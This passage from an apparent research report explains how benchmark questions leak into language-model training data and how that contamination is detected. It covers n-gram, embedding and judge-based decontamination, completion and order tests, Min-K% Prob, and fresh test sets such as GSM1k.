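Every method the developers named compares wording. Google mentioned a meaning-based check for Gemini 2.5 but did not explain it. The comparison also showed that, for newer releases, developers often either provide no information about decontamination or refer readers to an older report.

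A search for runs of 20 is very narrow. If the runs are counted in words, the pipe question contains only four, and changing any one of its 17 middle words would alter all four.

Smaller open projects are often more candid. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes a synthetic textbook corpus, reports flagging any document with a single 13-gram match but notes that this doesn't rule out paraphrased leaks.

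Another option is to remove the leaked questions from the test instead of the training data. *IronLLM* (2026) did this and compared scores on the original and cleaned benchmarks. Most differed by no more than 2.5 points. This is useful evidence about the effect of the copies that were found, but any copies that were missed would affect both scores.

### Rewording the test on purpose

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how badly text matching can fail. They had a language model reword each test question until a detector, such as an n-gram search, no longer caught it. They also translated questions into Chinese and programming tasks into other programming languages.

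They then fine-tuned small models on the reworded tests and gave them the originals:

| Model and test | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4's score of 67.0 percent on HumanEval. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions also raised the smaller Llama model's score, to 91.1 percent when the answer options were left untranslated.

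These gains are weak evidence about ordinary training, because for MMLU the models were trained on the reworded test 16 times, while a web corpus contains a few copies scattered among trillions of other tokens. But the experiment does show that a model can learn the answers to a test from text that an n-gram search does not flag.

### Searching by meaning

An alternative is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure for two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

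similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The pipe question and its taps version should score highly even though they share few words.

The threshold is hard to choose. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra questions but would miss reworded questions in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions, because they all use similar vocabulary.

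The LLM decontaminator uses embeddings only to find the training items most similar to each test question. A stronger model, such as GPT-4, then decides whether each item is really the same question.

The test used pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs matched a question with a reworded version of itself, and half were random. Each method received an F1 score, which combines the share of copies it found with the share of its flags that were correct. A search for runs of ten scored 0 on both reworded and translated questions because it found none of them. The LLM decontaminator scored at least 0.94. However, the random pairs were an easy test, since two random questions are much easier to tell apart than two similar ones.

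The method also found reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test questions (15.4 percent) in MathInstruct, a published fine-tuning dataset. The official MATH training set overlapped with the test too. For example, the test includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

NVIDIA used this approach on the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), combining n-grams and embeddings to select suspicious pairs and having Claude Opus 4.6 judge them. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500 had matches. Some matches were Chinese translations that also changed what the question asked for, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself.

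Nobody knows the true number of copies in a real dataset, so NVIDIA made its own. The team altered every question in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents at a computer's command line, in 13 ways, including cropping, paraphrase and translation. It also included hundreds of genuinely different tasks. With thresholds that raised no false alarms on those tasks, the three methods found these shares of the altered questions:

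| Method used alone | Altered questions found |
|---|---:|
| Shared runs of words | 26.3% |
| Embedding similarity | 61.2% |
| Language-model judge | 87.5% |

The harder test was GPQA Diamond, a set of short, difficult science questions. The three methods combined found 93 percent of the paraphrases but only 79 percent of the translations. They compare only the problem statements, so they would also miss a leaked answer posted without its question.

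Some methods fall between these two and need less computation. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a way to search very large corpora for runs of words that are similar but not identical. It lists 36 test questions that only this softer search flagged and gives the result of a manual check for each. The search could still miss a reworded question with its sentences in a different order.

### Looking for "soft contamination" in Olmo 3

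Spiesberger and colleagues have carried out the most ambitious search for semantic duplicates so far. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination. They chose Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. Its developers had already decontaminated that data.

They computed embeddings for all the data that Olmo's developers used after pretraining, plus 1 percent of the pretraining data. This took two days on eight high-end GPUs, so doing the same for the entire pretraining corpus could take up to a hundred times as long on the same machines. For each test problem, they took close matches from five datasets and used a Gemini model to identify the duplicates, then checked its results with a stronger Gemini model.

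They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. They found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

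Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent of them. All the methods combined removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

How alarming these figures are depends on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs they classified, the two problems were different tasks that required the same algorithm. Only a quarter of the pairs were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language.

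Many MBPP exercises are also so basic that any programming course would include them. One is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a three-line function that does this in another programming language.

Counting a problem as contaminated if it has just one duplicate also makes the result sensitive to false matches, since each problem had hundreds of possible matches. This hardly matters for MBPP, where 40 percent of the closest matches were duplicates. It could matter for CodeForces, where a typical problem had only a few duplicates. The first Gemini model marked none of 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs as duplicates, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent. The second check should have removed some of the false matches. The models also missed many real duplicates, which would lower the estimate.

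### What models gain from semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning in the training examples for the mysteries. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 scored 66.0 percent on the mysteries and 46.4 percent on MBPP.

| Training examples | Mysteries, practised half | Mysteries, other half | MBPP, practised half | MBPP, other half |
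|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The model improved just as much on the half of the mysteries it had not practised, so it can't have been recalling those answers. It seems to have learned how to solve this particular kind of mystery, perhaps with help from Claude's reasoning. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates made almost no difference.

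The researchers call this shallow generalization, because the model did no better on another set of detective puzzles. But Olmo 3 scored only 28 percent on those puzzles, when guessing would give about 24 percent, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. On the programming tasks, semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark, from 55 to 67 percent, which looks a lot like ordinary learning. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score.

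A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They then mixed reworded mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate, with four versions of each of 125 mysteries among 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the mysteries they had not practised than they did after training on clean data.

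For Olmo 3, part of that gap appeared because the clean model got worse late in training, and after five passes there was no difference. The researchers also took their rate of duplicates from basic Python exercises, even though they had found no duplicates of the mysteries in Olmo's data. That rate may be more realistic for school mathematics, where the same types of problem recur across textbooks, but nobody has estimated it for homework-answer sites.

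### How much good material would also go?

A developer worried about soft contamination could delete everything that resembles a test question. The objection is that this would also delete legitimate teaching material, and good evidence from mathematics supports that objection.

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, examined 16 open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, with 1.67 million items in total. She compared rules for removing copies of questions from six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. The table gives the results for pairs from three collections that she had set aside for testing, along with the number of items each rule would delete from all 16:

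| Removal rule | Flagged pairs that were real copies | Known copies found | Items deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact or near-exact wording | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Similar wording, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Similar wording, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Existing rule that includes a language-model judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

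The lowest threshold finds almost every known copy, but most of what it flags isn't a copy. In a separate sample, Xin checked 59 items that this rule would delete, and 52 were different problems. The rule with a judge deleted far less and made no confirmed mistakes, though only six of its deletions were in that sample. The share of copies found is also somewhat overstated for every rule, because it covers only pairs that the first search had already found.

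Even the strictest rule would delete less than 1 percent of the items, so a developer who cares more about clean scores than about some 16,000 training problems might accept the loss. But the loss would grow with the number of benchmarks, and it would fall on the standard problem types that tests and textbooks share, which a model may most need to practise.

### Where does a copy end and practice begin?

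Xin's count of 52 wrong deletions depends on treating problems with the same template but different numbers as different problems. Yang and colleagues found a pair of GSM8K questions, one in the training set and one in the test set, that pose the same puzzle about three people's ages with different names and numbers. They suspected that training on such pairs encourages models to memorise solutions, but they left open whether it counts as contamination and asked other researchers to debate the question.

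The 2026 studies answer in different ways. Applied to the pipe question, their definitions give roughly these results:

| Training text | Xin | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and a pool, 6 and 3 hours | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Pipes that take 10 and 15 hours | Not a copy | Copy, if the judge thinks it gives a serious unfair advantage | Probably a copy |
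| A general lesson on adding rates of work | Not a copy | Not a copy | Possibly a copy, if it supplies the key idea |

All three would remove the problem about the taps and the pool, which the K2 team's search for runs of eight would leave in. They differ on problems whose numbers have been changed, because such a problem can teach the template without giving away the answer, "2 hours".

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that there can be no universal line for what counts as contamination, because that depends on what the test is supposed to measure. They treat a reworded or translated question as a direct leak. A familiar template is a separate problem, since a new question can follow an old pattern without sharing any text with earlier questions.

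This seems right for pipe problems. If a benchmark is meant to show whether a model can do school algebra, removing every version with other numbers would take away the practice anyone needs to learn the subject. But if a developer presents the score as evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems, the same practice undermines the result, so no deletion rule can satisfy both purposes.

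Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a stronger objection, that models may not need to handle unfamiliar problems if developers can include examples of every common task in the training data. A model that had practised every type of homework question would still be useful to a student. The researchers accept this as a reasonable goal but want developers to state it when they report scores, and doubt that such training would fully replace the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

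Angulo and colleagues propose a test instead of a fixed limit on similarity. Before scoring a model, the developer chooses changes to the questions that shouldn't affect the skill being measured, such as new names or numbers, and then reports scores on both the original and changed questions. The test works even when nobody outside the company can search the training data.

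## Can memorized answers be detected from the model alone?

Memorized answers can sometimes be detected from the model alone. A model that completes a long test question word for word was almost certainly trained on that text. But current methods can miss training on leaked questions, and methods that check whether a single text was in the training data do little better than chance on ordinary pretraining data.

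Outsiders who can't search a model's training data for copies rely on tests of the model itself. The studies below again cover leaked text in general rather than homework-answer sites specifically.

### Completing a truncated question

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a question and check whether it produces the rest. For the pipe question, the model might be given "If one pipe fills an empty tank in 6 hours and another". The original continues "fills it in 3, how long do the two take together?", but "empties it in 8" would fit just as well, so an exact match is good evidence that the model has seen the question. A match is much weaker evidence if only "take together?" is missing, because almost any model could supply those words.

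*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) describes a version of this test for closed models. The tester sends the model the same fragment twice, with and without the dataset's name. In one example, GPT-4 reproduced the text exactly only when the prompt named the dataset. If the text were merely predictable, the name should have made little difference.

A failed completion proves much less, because a model may have learned the answer to a question that it can't recite.

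### What Qwen2.5 remembers of MATH-500

The best-known completion results concern Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of questions from several mathematics benchmarks. One MATH-500 question was how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors.

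The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60 percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder US contest) | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
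| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama's low scores show that most MATH-500 questions are hard to complete by guessing. The Qwen models also failed completely on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the models. These comparisons make the MATH-500 result very hard to explain without contamination.

Minerva Math dates from 2022, so the Qwen models could have been trained on it, yet they completed almost none of its questions. A benchmark can therefore be old without being memorized. Completion rates also depend on how much text is missing. When the models were given 80 percent of each question, Llama completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7 percent of AIME 2025, so the last fifth of a question is sometimes easy to guess.

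Qwen's private training data probably contained far more of MATH-500 than the 3 percent that an exact search found in DCLM-baseline.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models answered these incomplete questions correctly. Given the first 60 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer for 53.6 percent of MATH-500, and Llama for 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, Qwen was right on 2 percent and Llama on 1 percent.

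This doesn't prove that Qwen memorized the answers. In the example about 2²⁴, Qwen first wrote out the missing half of the question, and then had a complete problem to solve. A model that had seen only the questions, say on pages with the solutions behind a paywall, could produce a similar result. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning and even working Python code in Qwen's responses, and inferred that the training data may have included problems with detailed solutions. That is plausible, but a capable model also writes such solutions for problems it has never seen.

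### Why did random rewards raise Qwen's scores?

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a strange reinforcement learning result from Shao and colleagues (2025), who had rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random instead of for correct answers. The model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

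When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards again raised Qwen's score, as did rewards for matching a common wrong answer. But much of the improvement came from an artificially low starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does far worse when the question is placed in its official chat template, the standard text that marks the user's and the model's turns. Training with the template mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

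The team then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes, so that no website could have published the answers. They trained models on problems with 5 or 10 steps. The models improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse. The team concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the models to recall memorized answers.

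Their explanation depends on clipping, a rule that stops a single update from changing a token's probability too much. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction:

- A token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before the rule takes effect.
- A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule never stops it from rising.

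Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities about equally, but clipping leaves a slight bias towards tokens that were already very likely. If Qwen has memorized the answers to MATH-500, those tokens will tend to be correct.

The same clipping bias could strengthen other things Qwen does often. Shao and colleagues thought it favored reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third view, that the gains depend on the model's strength, because the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal and some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices.

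Two studies support opposing explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors recall, and looks inside Qwen's layers for a switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of questions. The effects differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Because the prompts contained no real question, there was no stored answer to retrieve. The paper's explanation is that random rewards can make an existing ability easier to use.

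The cause is still unknown. The arithmetic experiment doesn't settle it, because its problems are both new and of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They are long decimal calculations, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. The evidence that Qwen memorized MATH-500 questions is strong whatever the cause, since it comes from the completion test.

### Guessing a hidden answer option

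*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing for memorized multiple-choice questions by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to fill it in. A student who knows the subject can work out the right answer but has no obvious way to know the exact wording of a wrong one. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option word for word 52 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 57 percent of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100 percent.

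A model may be able to guess the missing option without having seen the test, because people write wrong options to match likely mistakes. If the options for the pipe question are 2 hours, 3 hours, 9 hours and a blank, a model could fill in the common mistake, "4.5 hours". Deng and colleagues filtered out questions with closely related options, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. They also tried hiding a word in the question, such as "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?", but many such words are easy to guess.

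Reddy and Karmakar used both versions on their 513 MMLU questions and six models, and reported signs of memorization for 72.5 percent of the questions on average. They counted a question if the model guessed the hidden word or got at least half the words of the hidden option. Models reproduced the whole option only 14.2 percent of the time. They compared the word guesses with a chance rate of about 0.002 percent, which makes the result look far more remarkable than it is because it treats every word in the vocabulary as equally likely to fit the sentence.

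Reddy and Karmakar's finding for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is probably an error. The model never reproduced an option or a word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6 percent. They call this pattern a "distributed memorization signature". In the same study, however, the model answered only 29 percent of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. The scoring program more likely misread its responses, perhaps because they contained extra text.

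A test like this needs a comparison with questions the models can't have seen. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on three older benchmarks. Memorization of the older questions could explain the difference, but so could less predictable wrong options in the new ones.

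### Comparing the order of the questions

A benchmark usually comes as a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and calculate for each block:

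s = log p(original order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

Here p is the probability the model gives the whole block of text. Without contamination, s should average about zero. If the average across the blocks is clearly above zero, the model probably trained on the file. Unlike the other methods, this one has a known false-alarm rate.

To check the detection method, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The method missed all three sets that appeared once. For the sets that appeared 10 times or more, the odds of getting such a strong result by chance were below one in ten billion. In another experiment, detection became reliable when a test set appeared about four times.

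The test showed little evidence of contamination in real models such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, apart from a borderline result for Mistral on ARC and hints of mild contamination on MMLU. The researchers had to leave out 14 of MMLU's 57 files because their order did not seem arbitrary.

Other studies found more signs of contamination, but their evidence is less convincing. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual comparison of models, used the same test and flagged Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma chat models on several datasets. One of these datasets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If those questions are next to each other in the file, a model could assign a higher probability to the original order without having seen it. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) covers 14 models and four benchmarks, and reports contamination for OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA. Its threshold allows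 a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per test, so 56 tests would produce about three false alarms by chance alone.

The order test is nearly useless for detecting training on homework-answer sites. Chegg or Brainly might publish hundreds of MMLU questions, each on its own page, and a model trained on those pages would still not assign a higher probability to the MMLU file's order than to a shuffled one. This helps explain why the test found so little even though web searches found a quarter or more of MMLU online.

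### Min-K% Prob

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked for a way to test any single text. Their method, Min-K% Prob, uses the probability that a model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Text the model has never seen usually contains a few surprising tokens, while familiar text should contain fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely k percent of tokens:

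Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only those least likely tokens, and E is how many there are. The researchers set k to 20, so for a text of ten tokens the score uses the lowest two. If their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02, the score is

(ln 0.05 + ln 0.02) / 2 = (−3.00 − 3.91) / 2 ≈ −3.45.

A model that had trained on the text might give the same two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, which gives a score of −1.06. The tester chooses a threshold and treats scores above it as a sign that the model trained on the text.

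Researchers usually judge such detectors by AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on old Wikipedia articles and articles about events after the models' training, and it averaged 0.72. It scored 0.86 at detecting benchmark questions that they had added to a small amount of further training for a Llama model. That result depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each update changes the model. When the rate was ten times lower, the AUC for CommonsenseQA fell from 0.80 to 0.59.

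Later results are worse. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports averages between 0.56 and 0.62 on five older open models, and between 0.53 and 0.58 for reworded texts.

Homework questions are particularly hard for this method. Shi and colleagues found that short texts are harder to classify than long ones, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data. The pipe question is short and has hardly any unusual words. The tester also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

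### Testing a whole dataset at once

Weak evidence from single texts can add up over a whole dataset. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict words in a passage, then ask again after showing it other passages from the same dataset. The extra passages usually help with unfamiliar text, but they can disrupt a memorized sequence. For one patent in a model's training data, the extra passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, while for a patent from 2025 they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

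Only about a tenth of word positions change in this way, so the method focuses on words that the passage shares with the added text. It needs only the model's output. On 11 open models, it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for Min-K% Prob. It mostly still worked after the models were trained as chatbots.

The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of the separation could come from changes in subject or style over time. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results for commercial models as mainly exploratory. Their method also can't show which questions in a benchmark leaked. If a quarter of the benchmark's questions came from scattered homework pages, the rest would probably weaken the signal.

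### Training that hides the evidence

A developer could also train on test questions deliberately. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could be detected. They added half the questions from six benchmarks to fine-tuning data, with worked solutions from a stronger model, then used ten detectors to try to tell those questions from the other half.

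In the first experiment they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on leaked and ordinary questions, then gave it reinforcement learning on clean ones. In the second, the leaked questions were the last thing that four existing reasoning models trained on. These are the AUCs for three of the detectors:

| Detector | After fine-tuning on leaked questions | After further reinforcement learning | Leak at the end of a reasoning model's training |
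|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiRA (compares the model with a reference model) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Completion test | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The completion test, which had worked well for Qwen and MATH-500, performed close to chance throughout. Min-K% Prob also fell close to chance after longer reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning made the leak harder to detect but did not remove its benefit. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6 percent on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5 percent for a model trained on clean data at both stages. Clipping seems to be responsible for the weaker detection here too. One detector's AUC fell by 14 points after ordinary reinforcement learning but by only 2 after reinforcement learning without clipping.

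In the second experiment, the average score of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 48.4 to 60.1 percent. The detectors failed because training on the leaked questions also made the models more confident on the unleaked half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned how to solve that kind of question rather than memorizing particular solutions. If so, the detectors missed the leak partly because there was little memorization to find. The inflated score is still a misleading measure of performance on unfamiliar problems.

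### The "Silicon Bureaucracy" audit

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a score depends on contamination, using 100 multiple-choice questions and 12 models. In the baseline, one copy of a model reads the question and passes it on as fully as it can to a second copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the noisy version, one to nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy receives all their versions together.

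With eight noisy copies of the questions, 10 of the 12 models beat their baseline, even though damaging the questions should not raise the score. With nine copies, the average gain was 8.6 points, counting models that did not improve as zero. Song and colleagues conclude that the fragments combine into cues that reactivate memories of the benchmark.

The comparison isn't fair, though, because the baseline uses one copy and the noisy version up to nine. Together, nine damaged copies can contain the whole question in several wordings, which may help even a model that has never seen it. With one copy on each side, noise turned 150 right answers into wrong ones and only 112 wrong answers into right ones, as one would expect. A better baseline would use nine careful copies. Running the audit on questions written after training would also show whether the gains require contamination. Until then,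 a large gain is a reason to investigate a model further, but it doesn't measure how much of the score comes from memory.

### Recall, ability and source

If a model completes the pipe question word for word and answers "2 hours", that is strong evidence that the question was in its training data. It doesn't show that the answer was there too, or that the model couldn't have solved the problem without having seen it. Qwen2.5, for example, recites MATH-500 questions, but Wu and colleagues found that it also does better than Llama on newer mathematics questions. Showing that a model depends on recall requires testing it on new or altered questions.

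No current detector identifies the website that a text came from, either. A question could have reached the model from Chegg, a scanned textbook, a copy of the benchmark on GitHub or another model's synthetic data, and the completion would look the same. A typo or an odd wrong answer found on only one site would be a better clue, but these sites copy from one another, so an auditor would still need the training data to be sure.

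## How do models score on questions they cannot have seen?

The strongest models score about as well on new questions as on old ones of similar difficulty, and they have solved mathematics problems that nobody had solved before. Some smaller models do noticeably worse on new questions. In the most careful comparison, the worst of them scored 8 percentage points lower on new school mathematics problems than on an old benchmark. But even models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so they had done more than memorize answers.

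Testing models on new questions removes any advantage from having seen leaked copies, whatever their source. The results below therefore concern leaked questions in general, except for one contest problem that has a close match on a tutoring site.

### How the comparison works

A new-question test uses questions that people wrote or published after a developer collected a model's training data. Researchers compare the model's score on them with its score on an older benchmark:

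gap = accuracy on old questions − accuracy on new questions

If the old and new questions are equally hard, a model that relies only on skill should have a gap near zero between its scores on them. A model that gets 80 percent of the old questions right and 72 percent of the new ones has a gap of 8 points, probably partly because it had seen the old questions or very similar ones.

The same gap would appear if the new questions were harder, and easier ones could hide contamination. Researchers can control the difficulty by writing questions to match an old benchmark, but this is slow and expensive. They can also wait for the next edition of an exam or contest, which costs little but may be harder or easier than last year's. Both kinds of test differ more from the old benchmark than one that only changes the numbers, which usually leaves the method of solution the same.

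### GSM1k, a copy of GSM8K written from scratch

GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of school word problems, was for years a standard test of reasoning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. The team that made it worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

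The writers used no language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took as many. Each new problem had to be solvable using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and its answer had to be a positive whole number. In one problem, someone buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 by selling them. The answer is a selling price of $44 per share.

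Reviewers checked each problem, and other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. Of the original 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage, and 1,375 passed a final quality audit. Because language models tend to do worse with larger numbers, the team dropped another 170 problems to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K.

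Zhang and colleagues then checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and paid them for finding the new one. People picked it 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. On average, people solved 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models they considered too old to have seen GSM8K. Both scored about the same on the two sets.

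The last check is weak because models that old solve very few problems of either kind. The timed test is more useful. It showed a difference small enough to be chance, and no sign that the new problems are harder. The number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty, as the team acknowledges, so the two sets are similar rather than identical.

The team kept GSM1k private to stop it from leaking. Testing a commercial model still meant sending the problems to its developer's servers, so the team also held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked that way.

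### Which models did worse on the new problems?

The largest drop was about 8 points, for the small model Yi-6B-Chat. The results differed sharply between families of models:

| Models | Scores on GSM1k compared with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Phi (Microsoft) and Mistral | Lower for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama | Lower, but less consistently |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | Little or no drop |
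| Mistral Large, the company's strongest model | Little or no drop |

If a model gets about 70 percent right on both sets, the gap between its scores has a standard error of nearly 2 points. An 8-point drop is far too large to be luck, but a 2-point drop in a single model means very little. The pattern across whole model families is better evidence than most individual scores.

Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on the old benchmark, which had exaggerated its ability. But it still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as much as Llama 2 70B, a model with more than 25 times as many parameters.

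The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data of that model alone.

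Leaked answers also add little to a score that is already high. A model that would get 95 percent of GSM8K right anyway would gain only about 1 point from memorizing a fifth of the test, too little for GSM1k to detect. The near-zero gaps are therefore good evidence that these models can score well without leaked answers, but they do little to show that the models never saw any.

### Did the drop come from memorized text?

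If a model memorized GSM8K, it should assign a high probability to the benchmark's text. Zhang and colleagues measured this for each model with a formula like that of Min-K% Prob, but summed over every token and divided by the number of characters, c:

score = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by characters rather than tokens makes the scores comparable between models that split text differently.

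Models with higher scores, measured as log-probability per character, tended to have larger drops. Each extra percentage point of drop was associated with a score 0.012 higher. For a text of 100 characters, about the length of the question on two pipes filling a tank, that difference adds 1.2 to the log-probability, which makes the whole text e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as likely under the model.

The link is fairly weak. The paper gives its strength as 0.36 but calls this figure a rank correlation in one place and the square of one in another. If it is the square, the correlation is 0.6. A correlation of 0.36 fits better with another rank measure in the paper, a Kendall's tau of 0.29, and would account for only about 13 percent of the variation in how the models rank.

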